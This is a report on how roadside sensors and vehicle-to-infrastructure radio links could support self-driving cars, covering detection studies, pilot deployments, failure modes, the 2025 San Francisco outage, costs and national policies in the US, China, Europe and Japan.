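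Nearly all of the gain comes from the better view. Doubling the radio delay would make the car travel only 0.4 metres further before braking. Judging whether the driver intends to stop is a bigger problem, because some people brake late, so an early alarm will sometimes be false. If the software waited until the driver needed to brake at 5 m/s², the alarm would come half a second later, and the self-driving car could still stop by braking at 3.3 m/s².

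*Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (Saravanan, Jammula and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on a real Waymo crash, in which a vehicle in the next lane hid another vehicle running a red light. The self-driving car's own lidar (a laser scanner) first detected the hidden vehicle at 21.6 metres. Adding a single traffic camera increased the detection distance to 76 metres. The team kept the self-driving car at the stop line throughout, so the test does not show whether earlier detection would have let it avoid the crash.

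### Messages and radios

Three kinds of message matter most to a self-driving car at a junction. A signal phase and timing message (SPaT) gives the colour of each light and when it is due to change. A MAP message describes the lanes and which signals apply to them, which the car needs to identify the light for its own lane. A collective perception message, the kind used in the red-light example, lists the vehicles and people that the roadside sensors have detected.

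ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has standardised the collective perception message, which describes each object by properties such as position and speed rather than sending raw images. *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception* (Shan, Narula and colleagues, 2020) explains that this lets equipment from different makers work together and uses much less of the radio channel.

Two kinds of radio can carry these messages. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) is related to Wi-Fi and lets cars and roadside units transmit directly to each other. Cellular V2X is based on mobile phone technology and can send messages directly or through a phone network. Neither kind can receive the other's messages, so a city that picks the wrong one may have to replace its equipment. Wyoming had to switch to cellular V2X after American regulators decided to phase out DSRC.

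Messages can also fill the radio channel at a busy junction. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, simulated dense traffic using 5G radios and records of real objects. They found that the choice of objects to report and the way radios share the channel affect each other so much that engineers should design them together.

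### Levels of road support

The operator of a self-driving car also needs to know what help a given road provides. *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving* (Carreras, Daura and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scale for rating that help. It was part of INFRAMIX, the European project that also simulated dedicated lanes. Carreras, Daura and their colleagues worked for motorway operators in Spain and Austria.

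| Level | What the road provides |
|---|---|
| E | Nothing beyond ordinary signs and markings |
| D | A digital map with permanent signs |
| C | Digital updates on roadworks, accidents, weather and variable signs |
| B | Positions of nearby traffic from roadside sensors |
| A | Advice to particular vehicles on speed, spacing or lane |

The red-light warning requires level B. AustriaTech gives an example of level A in which the road sends a vehicle an instruction to change lanes because of roadworks 500 metres ahead. Level C includes the kind of lane-closure feed that Andrew Ng proposed in 2016.

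A road's infrastructure support level can vary along its length. The Austrian motorway operator stores the levels in a database that, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving*, could later be used to raise or lower the level of individual stretches as conditions change. That would be useful when a sensor fails, because a car's software needs current information about the support the road provides.

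According to the INFRAMIX project's summary on CORDIS, this support improved safety through speed recommendations and could cut delays at bottlenecks by more than 14 percent even with few connected and automated vehicles. These results rely heavily on simulation, and the summary gives no figure for crashes.

### How much better the car can detect things

Roadside sensors help a lot when something blocks the car's view, but otherwise hardly at all. In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated emergency-braking tests from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. They placed 12 sensor units on lamp posts and traffic lights around a junction and counted how often the car would have data on the danger in time to stop.

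| Danger | Collisions avoided by the car alone | With the best roadside units |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles | 66% | 100% |
| Cyclist emerges from behind a wall | 33% | 100% |
| Cyclist rides ahead in plain view | 100% | 100% |

Placement mattered a great deal. Four of the 12 units pointed the wrong way to help with the pedestrian behind the parked vehicles. The simulation also allowed only 25 milliseconds for processing and communication, compared with the 80 that Yang and colleagues measured. A car at 60 km/h would travel about 0.9 metres in the extra time, enough to turn a few near-misses into crashes.

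*CoInfra* (2025) used real sensors to record traffic at a roundabout in good and bad weather. It found that several roadside units together could greatly restore a car's awareness of the road users that mattered most for safety, where obstructions, distance or a poor viewpoint most limited the car's own sensors.

But the method whose output is easiest to send by radio is weakest at detecting pedestrians and cyclists. Yang and colleagues used the same recordings to compare two ways of combining the sensors. In one, each unit detected objects separately and sent only a list. In the other, a computer combined the raw data from all the units before detecting objects. They scored both by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses objects or reports ones that don't exist. For vehicles, the lists scored 0.91 and the combined data 0.995. For pedestrians, cyclists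 and scooter riders, the lists scored 0.36 and the combined data 0.62. In heavy snow, the lists' score for this group fell to 0.33. A person who is only partly visible to each sensor may not appear on any list.

### Driving on roadside data

A few teams have gone further and driven cars using what roadside sensors detect. In Australia, Shan and colleagues had an automated car interact with walking and running pedestrians without using its own sensors to detect them. The car used its cameras only to record video and its lidar only to help locate itself. The roadside unit was accurate to within 0.4 metres in a separate test, but its range was only about 20 metres for pedestrians and 40 for cars. A car travelling at 54 km/h needs roughly 20 metres to stop, so the unit would have to stand close to where people cross.

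Baidu tried the same idea on public roads. In May 2021, the company and Tsinghua University presented Apollo Air, a system in which a car with no sensors of its own relies on roadside sensors. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Baidu said it had tested the system in Level 4 driving. The company also told Shift Magazine (2021) that cellular V2X had reduced interventions and disengagements in its automated cars by 62 percent and the time its robotaxis spent stuck in congestion by 30 percent. These are the company's own figures, and not every intervention prevents a crash, since a safety driver may intervene when the car is merely slow or cannot determine how to proceed.

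In the Tokyo trial, Yu and colleagues had the roadside computer take over the car's steering and speed within 25 metres of the junction. The on-board system kept control until the handover was complete. When a pedestrian came out of a blind spot, the car stopped 8.5 metres away, compared with 3.2 metres when the on-board system was in control. It also got through the junction in 12.1 seconds instead of 15.2.

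The car received the roadside detections in both cases, so the comparison measures the benefit of central control, not the benefit of seeing round the corner. The trial also used one real car and one simulated car. Stopping further from the pedestrian isn't necessarily safer when the shorter distance is already enough to avoid a collision.

### Do the links reduce crashes?

These trials show that roadside sensors or radio links can help a car detect more, detect it earlier or stop further away, but none shows that they reduce crashes. It is reasonable to expect fewer crashes as a result, but how many fewer is unknown.

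The standard research methods make this hard to find out. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most collections of V2X recordings are used to compare the path the driving software plans with the path the recorded car took. The software's decisions don't affect what happens next in a recording, so the recordings can't show whether a warning about a hidden pedestrian would have made it brake in time. The paper offers a simulator in which the software's decisions do affect what happens next. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes a project at a real junction in New York, but the project measures risky encounters, and people check the tracks its software produces.

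The largest field trials gave warnings to human drivers. From 2015, the US Department of Transportation funded pilots in New York, Tampa and Wyoming. In New York, about 3,000 city vehicles had radios, and USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2025) reports that warnings cut red-light running by 41 percent and unsafe lane changes by 46 percent. These figures measure driver behavior rather than crashes, but they suggest a second way radio links could help in mixed traffic, because a human driver who heeds a red-light warning is less of a danger to a self-driving car on the cross street.

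Tampa's pilot is weaker evidence of crash reduction than its figures suggest. Traffic Technology Today reported that it "prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes" and avoided 17 potential collisions between vehicles. The head of planning at the agency that ran the pilot said every alert represented a person who had avoided an incident, but many drivers who receive an alert would have braked anyway. USDOT's *Before-and-After Study of Connected Vehicle Applications Reveals Mobility Benefits in Travel Time* (2021) found lower rates of conflicts in the pilot, but the pandemic makes such comparisons doubtful. Hartman, Wunderlich and colleagues (2023) say in *Advancing Interoperable Connectivity Deployment* that the fall in traffic, which was sharpest in New York and Tampa, made it harder to identify the technology's effect.

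Waymo's crash record gives a rough idea of how much roadside sensors could help a good self-driving car. Of the company's roughly 182 injury crashes, 31 involved pedestrians, cyclists or other vehicles at junctions. If roadside sensors had prevented all 31, injury crashes would have fallen by about 17 percent. The sensors would have helped much less with the 88 front-to-rear crashes, because a driver who follows too closely is usually in plain view of the car. A less capable self-driving car might benefit more.

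Even a large benefit would take a very long time to prove. Waymo's cars now have an injury crash with another vehicle at a junction about once every 18 million miles. If roadside units halved that rate, a trial would need, by a simple approximation, about 850 million miles on equipped streets and as many on ordinary ones to have a good chance of detecting the change. Researchers will therefore have to use near-misses to judge the benefit for years, as they do in simulations.

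### How the links fail

The delays in the red-light example were small because the message was small. *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) reports that messages of about 0.1 megabytes, containing partly processed sensor data, took 893 milliseconds to arrive over real cellular V2X radios. At 20 m/s, the red-light runner would travel 18 metres in that time. The detection score fell from 70 to 54 out of 100. Another method sent ten times as much data and had a delay of nearly ten seconds, too long to prevent the crash. Richer data would help with the pedestrians that a simple list misses, but these radios can't carry it fast enough. The paper proposes letting the full picture arrive late and sending fresh data only for the parts of the scene that matter most.

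Software can compensate for a delay by predicting where each object has moved. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, this reduced the average position error from 3.3 to 2.5 metres. That is still most of a lane's width, which is accurate enough to warn that a car is coming but not to choose a path around it.

The American pilot projects had a lot of trouble locating vehicles and pedestrians. Tall buildings in New York blocked or reflected satellite signals, so vendors had to add motion sensors, map matching and distance measurements from roadside units. In Tampa, a phone app could not distinguish a pedestrian standing on the pavement from one stepping into the road, which caused many false alarms. The team replaced the phone's position with data from lidar beside the crossing. A junction map can also go out of date, such as when a city repaints the lanes. A car might then apply the wrong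 signal to its lane even though every device is working as designed.

Somebody could also send false messages. To prevent this, each device in the pilots signed its messages with a digital certificate, and receivers could reject a message without a valid one. But a signature only verifies the sender, so a hacked unit or one with a misaligned camera can still sign a false report. A false warning might make a self-driving car brake in front of a human driver who is following too closely, and a false "all clear" could be worse. The car can check messages against its own sensors, but it can't do this for the area hidden behind the building, where it most needs the information.

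At all three sites, the certificates kept expiring, and many vehicles could not fetch new ones. Tampa avoided this by loading three years' worth in advance, although a stolen device could then pass as legitimate for longer. Some vendors' equipment was unreliable, and nearly everything needed more testing and adjustment than expected. A city that installs thousands of units will have to maintain them long after the launch.

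Coverage was also patchy. Interference from an amateur radio operator in Tampa cut upload speeds by up to half. In Wyoming, lorry trailers blocked the signal from antennas on the cab roof until the team moved them to the side mirrors. Much of the state's long motorway had no DSRC coverage, so Wyoming used satellites to send travel information to drivers there.

It is also unclear who would pay after a crash. If a roadside unit fails to report a cyclist, the injured person might blame the city that owns the unit, the firm that maintains it or the company whose car relied on it. Responsibility is easiest to assign when the unit only sends warnings and the car makes every decision. If the roadside computer steers, as in the Tokyo system, the computer's owner is in effect driving the car and could hardly avoid responsibility.

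### Why the car must cope without help

These failures are the main reason developers want a car that is safe without outside help. Waymo says it has always designed its system "for the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails" (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). Brad Templeton's rule against changing the infrastructure leads to the same policy.

Others reply that roadside sensors and radio links can make a car safer even if it is already safe on its own. Traffic Technology Today describes Apollo Air as providing "safety redundancy", even though Baidu tested it on cars without sensors. In October 2026, Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrated systems that link cars to the road and the cloud. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) contrasts this strategy with relying only on artificial intelligence in the vehicle.

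The two positions are compatible if the car treats a missing message as normal. Saravanan and colleagues' software does this by combining roadside detections with the car's own when they arrive and continuing without them when they don't. If both detect the same vehicle, it keeps the car's own detection, which is more accurate. A cautious designer would also allow a message to slow the car, but never to make it enter a space it would otherwise have classified as unsafe. A false message could then cause an unnecessary stop, but could not send the car into a hidden cyclist.

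Roadside sensors may also make better backups than extra sensors on the car. The Mobileye engineers' safety calculation depended on two sensing systems that fail independently, which is hard to achieve when both are on the same car and have the same view. A camera on a pole has a different view, though rain can still affect it and the car's sensors at the same time.

The safety benefit could disappear if companies used the roadside equipment to let their cars drive faster. A car that slows down at blind corners today might take them at full speed once the city has installed cameras. If a camera then failed, the car would be in more danger than before the installation, unless its software detected the failure and slowed the car down.

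### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers and disabled hundreds of traffic signals. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymos stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

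The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation before proceeding, and with so many signals out, the requests piled up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

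The cars were therefore less independent than Waymo's stated policy suggests. They could drive without working signals, but sometimes needed timely help from outside the car. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. Human drivers also struggled, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions, but human drivers did not have to wait in a queue for remote confirmation.

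The stalled cars also blocked one another. A Stanford CIS commentary suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard when the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent. A system that coordinated the whole fleet could work out the order, but the cars would then depend on that system too.

Waymo responded by sending every car more information about regional power cuts, so that it could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is also outside help, of a kind that a car can use without depending on it. A radio on a traffic signal would have failed along with the lights that Saturday unless it had its own power supply. The sensor units at Yang and colleagues' roundabout had solar power controllers, but they sent their data over a phone network, which also needs electricity.

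## What connected roads cost and who has built them

The radio, or roadside unit, is one of the cheaper parts of a connected junction. Tennessee's transport department expects to pay $3,000 to $5,000 for each one, including integration, according to USDOT's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025). If the site has no data connection, laying fibre to it costs at least another $20,000. A mobile phone link costs $1,000 to $1,500 to set up, plus a monthly data charge.

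ITS America (2023), an association that promotes transport technology, estimated that equipping a whole junction costs $7,000 to $15,000 if the signal cabinet has room and the controller can supply the data. That covers the radio, a digital map of the lanes, security certificates and accuracy checks. Formal planning and procurement can raise the cost to as much as $50,000. Older junctions need more work, and junctions that must detect vehicles also need sensors.

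| Equipment | Cost to install |
|---|---|
| Radio, map and checks at a junction that is ready for them | $7,000–15,000 |
| New signal cabinet and controller | $20,000–25,000 more |
| Radar or similar detection | $20,000–40,000 more |
| Junction that needs everything | $47,000–80,000 |

Equipping a junction in Maryland for a pilot that warned drivers about pedestrians cost slightly more than the top of this range. The total was $84,000, including cameras and a year's maintenance, according to USDOT's 2023 report on the pilot. About $34,000 of that went on the state's own management, design, approvals and installation work, and a state that equipped hundreds of junctions could probably spend less on each.

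Estimates of yearly upkeep differ widely. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Survey Study from 39 State DOTs Revealed Annual Roadside Units* (2024), which summarises a survey of 39 state transport departments, puts routine maintenance at $1,800 to $3,500 a year per roadside unit, "or 2% to 5%" of the original cost. These ranges don't match, because 5 percent of the survey's average site cost of $7,450 is only about $370. The dollar figures are more believable, because security certificates and management software alone would cost $960 to $2,880 a year per unit in Tennessee, and Columbus, Ohio, paid $150,000 a year to maintain 100 units.

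On motorways, the cost depends mostly on whether fibre is already in place. USDOT's *The Cost To Implement a Roadside Unit (RSU) Network With One Kilometer* (2023) gives rough ten-year costs for one roadside unit per kilometre, which work out at about $32,000 a mile where a wired network exists and $84,000 where the operator has to lay fibre.

Nashville's Interstate 24 already had 67 gantries and nearly 40 miles of fibre along a 28-mile stretch. Replacing its old radios would still cost $1.8 million, or $64,000 a mile, according to USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section* (2025), though a table in the same summary gives $950,000. The full plan adds connected signals, warnings of queues and lane closures, and radios for 419 vehicles. Its listed costs total $11.3 million, or about $400,000 a mile, plus $20,000 a mile in yearly upkeep.

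### The bill for every American traffic signal

The United States has about 330,000 junctions with traffic signals. A federal study in 2004 estimated that 75 percent of them needed upgrades, improvements or new timings, and ITS America assumes that this is still true. If all of those needed a new cabinet and controller, the national bill would be:

| What the junctions get | Cost to install |
|---|---|
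| Radios only, as if every junction were ready | $2.3–5.0 billion |
| Radios, with new cabinets and controllers at 75 percent | $7.3–11.1 billion |
| The same, with detection at every junction | $13.9–24.3 billion |

The 75 percent assumption probably overstates the cost, since some of those signals needed only new timings. ITS America estimates $6.5 billion for 250,000 junctions, or $26,000 each. At that rate, equipping all 330,000 would cost $8.6 billion. Upkeep at the survey's rates would add $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year, so ten years of upkeep could cost about as much as installing the radios and cabinets.

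Without detection, a junction can send a car the colour of the light but not a warning that somebody is about to run a red. The red-light warning in the previous section therefore requires the most expensive version, and even that may be inadequate if the radar is only good enough to control the signals.

American governments together spend well over $200 billion a year on roads. Radios and cabinets for every signal would cost less than 6 percent of one year's spending, and detection would bring the total to about 12 percent at most. The country could afford this, but technology has received only about a tenth of one percent of past spending, according to ITS America's *Advancing a Surface Transportation Proposal That Focuses on America's Most Fundamental Infrastructure* (2025), which asks for $5 billion in dedicated funding. In May 2026 a House committee approved a bill with roughly $580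 billion for surface transport over five years, AASHTO Journal's *House T&I Approves Transportation Reauthorization Bill* reports. A tenth of one percent of that would be about $580 million, less than a tenth of the cost of ITS America's plan for 250,000 junctions.

Equipping the cars would cost more than equipping the junctions. A 2018 industry study estimated that a radio would cost about $61 if it was built as one unit with the car's cellular modem and shared its satellite receiver, and $160 to $171 if it was integrated with an existing control unit. USDOT (2017) expected a cost of $341 to $350 per vehicle by 2020. At $61 to $350 per vehicle, carmakers would spend $1 billion to $5.6 billion a year to equip 16 million new cars and light trucks, and a total of $18 billion to $102 billion by the time all 290 million vehicles had radios. Adding radios to existing vehicles at Tennessee's price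 of $2,000 to $3,000 each would cost at least $580 billion, as much as the whole House bill.

A self-driving fleet is much cheaper to equip because it is small. Radios for the 20,000 vehicles Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would cost $140 million at $7,000 a car, the highest figure in the Nashville plan. But radios and cabinets at every American traffic signal would cost more than $360,000 per car if only those 20,000 cars used them.

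A single city is a more realistic place to start. San Francisco has about 1,300 traffic signals, so equipping them all with detection might cost $60 million to $105 million, or roughly $50,000 to $90,000 for each Waymo in the area. The company or the city could spend much less by equipping only junctions with blocked views and a record of crashes.

### Why neither side goes first

A radio link works only if both the junction and the car are equipped. If a fraction *q* of junctions and a fraction *r* of cars are equipped, and the cars pass through junctions at random, the fraction of passages that benefit is *q* × *r*.

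| Junctions equipped (*q*) | Cars equipped (*r*) | Passages that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

A city gains nothing from putting radios at every junction if no cars have them, and car buyers face the same problem in reverse. If the shares of junctions and cars with radios grow together, half of the possible benefit arrives only when each share has passed 71 percent, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. ITS America calls this a "hockey stick value proposition" and considers it the key challenge. Roadside sensors reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the car that needs the warning must still be able to receive it.

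Cities can avoid this problem by starting with vehicles they control. If every bus has a radio, *r* is 1 for buses, and each equipped junction can immediately hold a green light for them. ITS America cites studies from Utah in which such systems improved bus reliability by 6 percent and cut snowplough travel times to almost half. American projects have mostly started with fleets. A USDOT presentation from 2025 describes one with 2,437 roadside units but only 215 vehicle units, on buses, snowploughs, emergency vehicles and other fleets. Maricopa County in Arizona planned 750 roadside units and 400 vehicle units, all on fleet vehicles. The local benefits can justify the cost of these projects, but they don't include protecting self-driving cars from human drivers who run red lights.

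Cars can receive less urgent messages over a mobile connection. Every driverless taxi and nearly every new car already has one, so a city can reach them by publishing its lane closures online, without installing roadside radios. On motorways, sending information this way costs about $1,400 a kilometre each year, compared with $2,000 to $5,200 for roadside units, according to estimates in USDOT's 2023 summary of roadside network costs.

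### American policy since 1999

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio use, reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum near 5.9 GHz for communication between vehicles and roads. The intended technology was DSRC, the Wi-Fi-like radio, but few carmakers or road agencies used it.

Late in the Obama administration, the road safety regulator tried to solve the adoption problem by proposing to require the radios in all new cars and light trucks. It estimated that two warnings, about crossing traffic and left turns, would eventually prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year. The regulator dropped the idea during the first Trump administration, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*, and formally withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

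By then the FCC had taken back most of the spectrum, opening 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar devices in 2020 and keeping 30 for cellular V2X. FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) explains that the promised services had not appeared in 20 years and that other technologies could provide many of them. An objection filed with NTIA, which manages the federal government's own radio use, warned that the cut would limit the messages cars could send and hold back cooperative automated driving. ITS America and the association of state highway officials sued to keep the full band, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

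The FCC's rule of November 2024 set the technical limits for cellular V2X and gave road agencies until 14 December 2026, the last day for existing DSRC licences, to stop using DSRC (FCC, 2024). Utah's transport department, which had installed DSRC radios, wanted the makers and users of the new Wi-Fi equipment to pay for replacing them. Cable companies replied that the licence holders had failed to make real use of the band for two decades. The FCC refused any compensation, so the agencies that had adopted DSRC early had to pay for equipment twice, which may make other cities reluctant to be early adopters.

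The smaller band matters more to self-driving cars than to human drivers. The FCC thinks 30 megahertz is enough for basic safety messages, such as the colour of a light. Carmakers asked for another 40 megahertz for advanced uses, and the Institute of Transportation Engineers warned that without more spectrum, cars would probably have to do without collective perception messages, which a self-driving car would need in order to see round a corner. The FCC replied that cellular V2X was just starting, and that the industry should test the limits of the present band before asking for more.

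### The 2024 plan and what followed

In August 2024 the Transportation Department published a national plan, USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), with targets for roads and cars:

| By the end of | Signalised junctions equipped in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | two carmakers producing equipped cars or committed to doing so |
| 2031 | 50% | five equipped models |
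| 2036 | 85% | 20 equipped models from six carmakers |

The plan also aims to equip 75 percent of the country's junctions by 2036, but its target for cars is much lower. If the 20 models made up a tenth of new sales for five years, about 8 million vehicles, or 2.8 percent of those on the road, would have radios. Even with three-quarters of junctions equipped, only about 2 percent of passages through junctions would benefit. The department called its targets aspirational, and they came with no legal requirement or dedicated money.

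Smaller projects continued after the change of administration in 2025. The department had awarded $60 million to sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah in June 2024, according to AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Unveils National V2X Deployment Plan* (2024). All three were still operating in mid-2026, when the department's office for transport technology described a test of 15 uses of connected-vehicle technology at the Texas site (ITS JPO, 2026). The office also described funding of up to $17 million for prototype junction safety systems and a planned $20 million for "digital infrastructure" on major routes, but did not mention the 2024 targets.

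These sums are far too small to meet the targets. GovCIO Media's *DOT's Vision for AI-Powered Digital Corridors for Interstate Travel* reports that each participating state will get $200,000 for digital projects, which would pay for radios at 13 to 28 junctions if those junctions needed no other work. Equipment also varies from place to place. ITS America's *Digital Corridors Initiative (DCI) Coalition* describes the country's digital road infrastructure as still "fragmented across jurisdictions, agencies, and sectors".

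### China's pilot cities

China has put far more public money into roadside equipment. In July 2024 five ministries named 20 pilots for what they call vehicle–road–cloud integration, including ones in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Wuhan. In each pilot, roadside sensors and radios send data to a shared city computing platform, which sends information back to vehicles. The pilots run until the end of 2026.

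Beijing planned to spend about 9.9 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) on a project covering some 6,000 junctions. That is about $230,000 per junction, three to five times the American estimate for a junction that needs all the equipment, though the Beijing figure also includes computing and networks. Wuhan approved a project of about 17 billion yuan, but that figure includes parking and industrial buildings, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a junction.

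The ministries also asked for radios in half of new public vehicles, such as buses and taxis, and encouraged carmakers to fit them in private cars with driver assistance. This approach addresses both roads and vehicles at once, which the American plan does not. But few private cars in China have direct V2X radios, so even a city with sensors at every junction may reach only a small share of its traffic directly.

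In China, national ministries can set a common direction, and city governments and state-owned companies can equip roads accordingly without waiting for carmakers. The risk is that cities install equipment because the central government wants it and local suppliers profit from it, so the number of equipped junctions is a poor measure of success. A useful assessment would measure how many cars act on the messages the equipment sends and whether crashes fall.

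### Europe and Japan

European governments have concentrated on motorways, where one operator often controls hundreds of kilometres. Austria's state-owned motorway company has been installing roadside units and pays for them largely from tolls. Other countries pay from their national road budgets, often with a contribution from the European Union. The equipment mostly warns human drivers about roadworks, stopped vehicles and bad weather. City junctions are harder to equip because each municipality runs its own signals.

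Europe also has a mass-market car with a radio for exchanging data with other cars and roadside equipment, which the United States lacks. Volkswagen has fitted one as standard in the Golf since late 2019, though no law requires it. But European governments and carmakers could not agree on one kind of radio. In 2019 the EU's member states rejected rules that favoured the Wi-Fi-based type Volkswagen uses, after supporters of cellular V2X objected. A 2023 EU law takes a cheaper approach. It requires governments to publish data such as speed limits and road closures in digital form, which a car can receive over any connection.

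Japan has come closest to getting radios into most cars, by giving drivers another reason to buy one. More than nine in ten vehicles on its toll expressways have an electronic toll unit, which drivers buy to avoid stopping and to get discounts. A newer version also receives traffic and hazard warnings from equipment at about 1,600 places on the expressways, much of it paid for by tolls. Japan has made less progress at ordinary junctions. Toyota has sold cars since 2015 that can receive signals and warnings from junctions, but the police, who run Japan's traffic lights, have equipped only a small number of junctions to send them.

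### Can local agencies run smart roads?

Thousands of agencies are responsible for America's traffic signals. Some state transport departments operate many signals and others none, but ITS America proposes that every state department write a plan and oversee the work, because no other body covers the whole state. A federal grant can pay to install the equipment, but a town then has to pay several thousand dollars per junction every few years to keep it working, from the same budget that covers pothole repairs and streetlights.

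Randal O'Toole made an early sceptical case in a 2014 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He doubted that public agencies that struggle to keep ordinary traffic signals properly timed could run smart roads. ITS America's own assumption that three-quarters of signals still need work supports his doubt, as does its warning that connected equipment will need a higher standard of care than ordinary signals because vehicles will rely on its data for "life-safety decisions".

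Supporters can reply that the same upgrade fixes both problems, since a new controller can both improve signal timing and supply data to cars. Agencies with more than 500 signals each control most of the country's signals and are the most likely to have engineers who can maintain the equipment. So O'Toole's objection is a good reason not to make a car's safety depend on every small town's radios, but a weaker reason to stop a large city from installing its own.

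Privacy is a further obstacle. Equipped cars broadcast their position and speed many times a minute, and a city that stored those messages could work out where people had been. Under the 2024 American plan, agencies should collect as little personal information as possible, keep it briefly and offer people a choice. Offering a choice is difficult where the equipment includes cameras, because they also record people without radios. A central platform, like those in China's pilot cities, makes the data more useful for managing traffic but also makes it easier for the authorities to track someone across a city.

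### The benefits for human drivers

The strongest argument for paying for connected roads is that human drivers could benefit from them too, so a city would not have to justify the cost by its few self-driving cars alone. In New York's pilot, drivers who received warnings ran fewer red lights. ITS America reports that school buses in Fulton County, Georgia, used over 10 percent less fuel when they got priority at signals.

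The equipment would have to save few lives to justify its cost. Over ten years, ITS America's 250,000 junctions would cost $6.5 billion to equip and perhaps $4.5 billion to $8.8 billion to maintain. At the government's value of $13.7 million for each death prevented, they would break even by preventing about 80 to 110 deaths a year, or 0.3 percent of American road deaths at most. Putting radios in every new car would raise the break-even number to between 150 and 520. The regulator's old estimate was well above this: it expected just two warnings to prevent 987 to 1,366 deaths a year.

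But cars send both of those warnings directly to each other, without roadside units, so the estimate supports requiring radios in cars more than it supports equipping junctions. It also applies only once nearly every car has a radio. If only 2 percent of passages benefited, as in the example based on the 2024 plan, the junctions would have to prevent the same 80 to 110 deaths a year.
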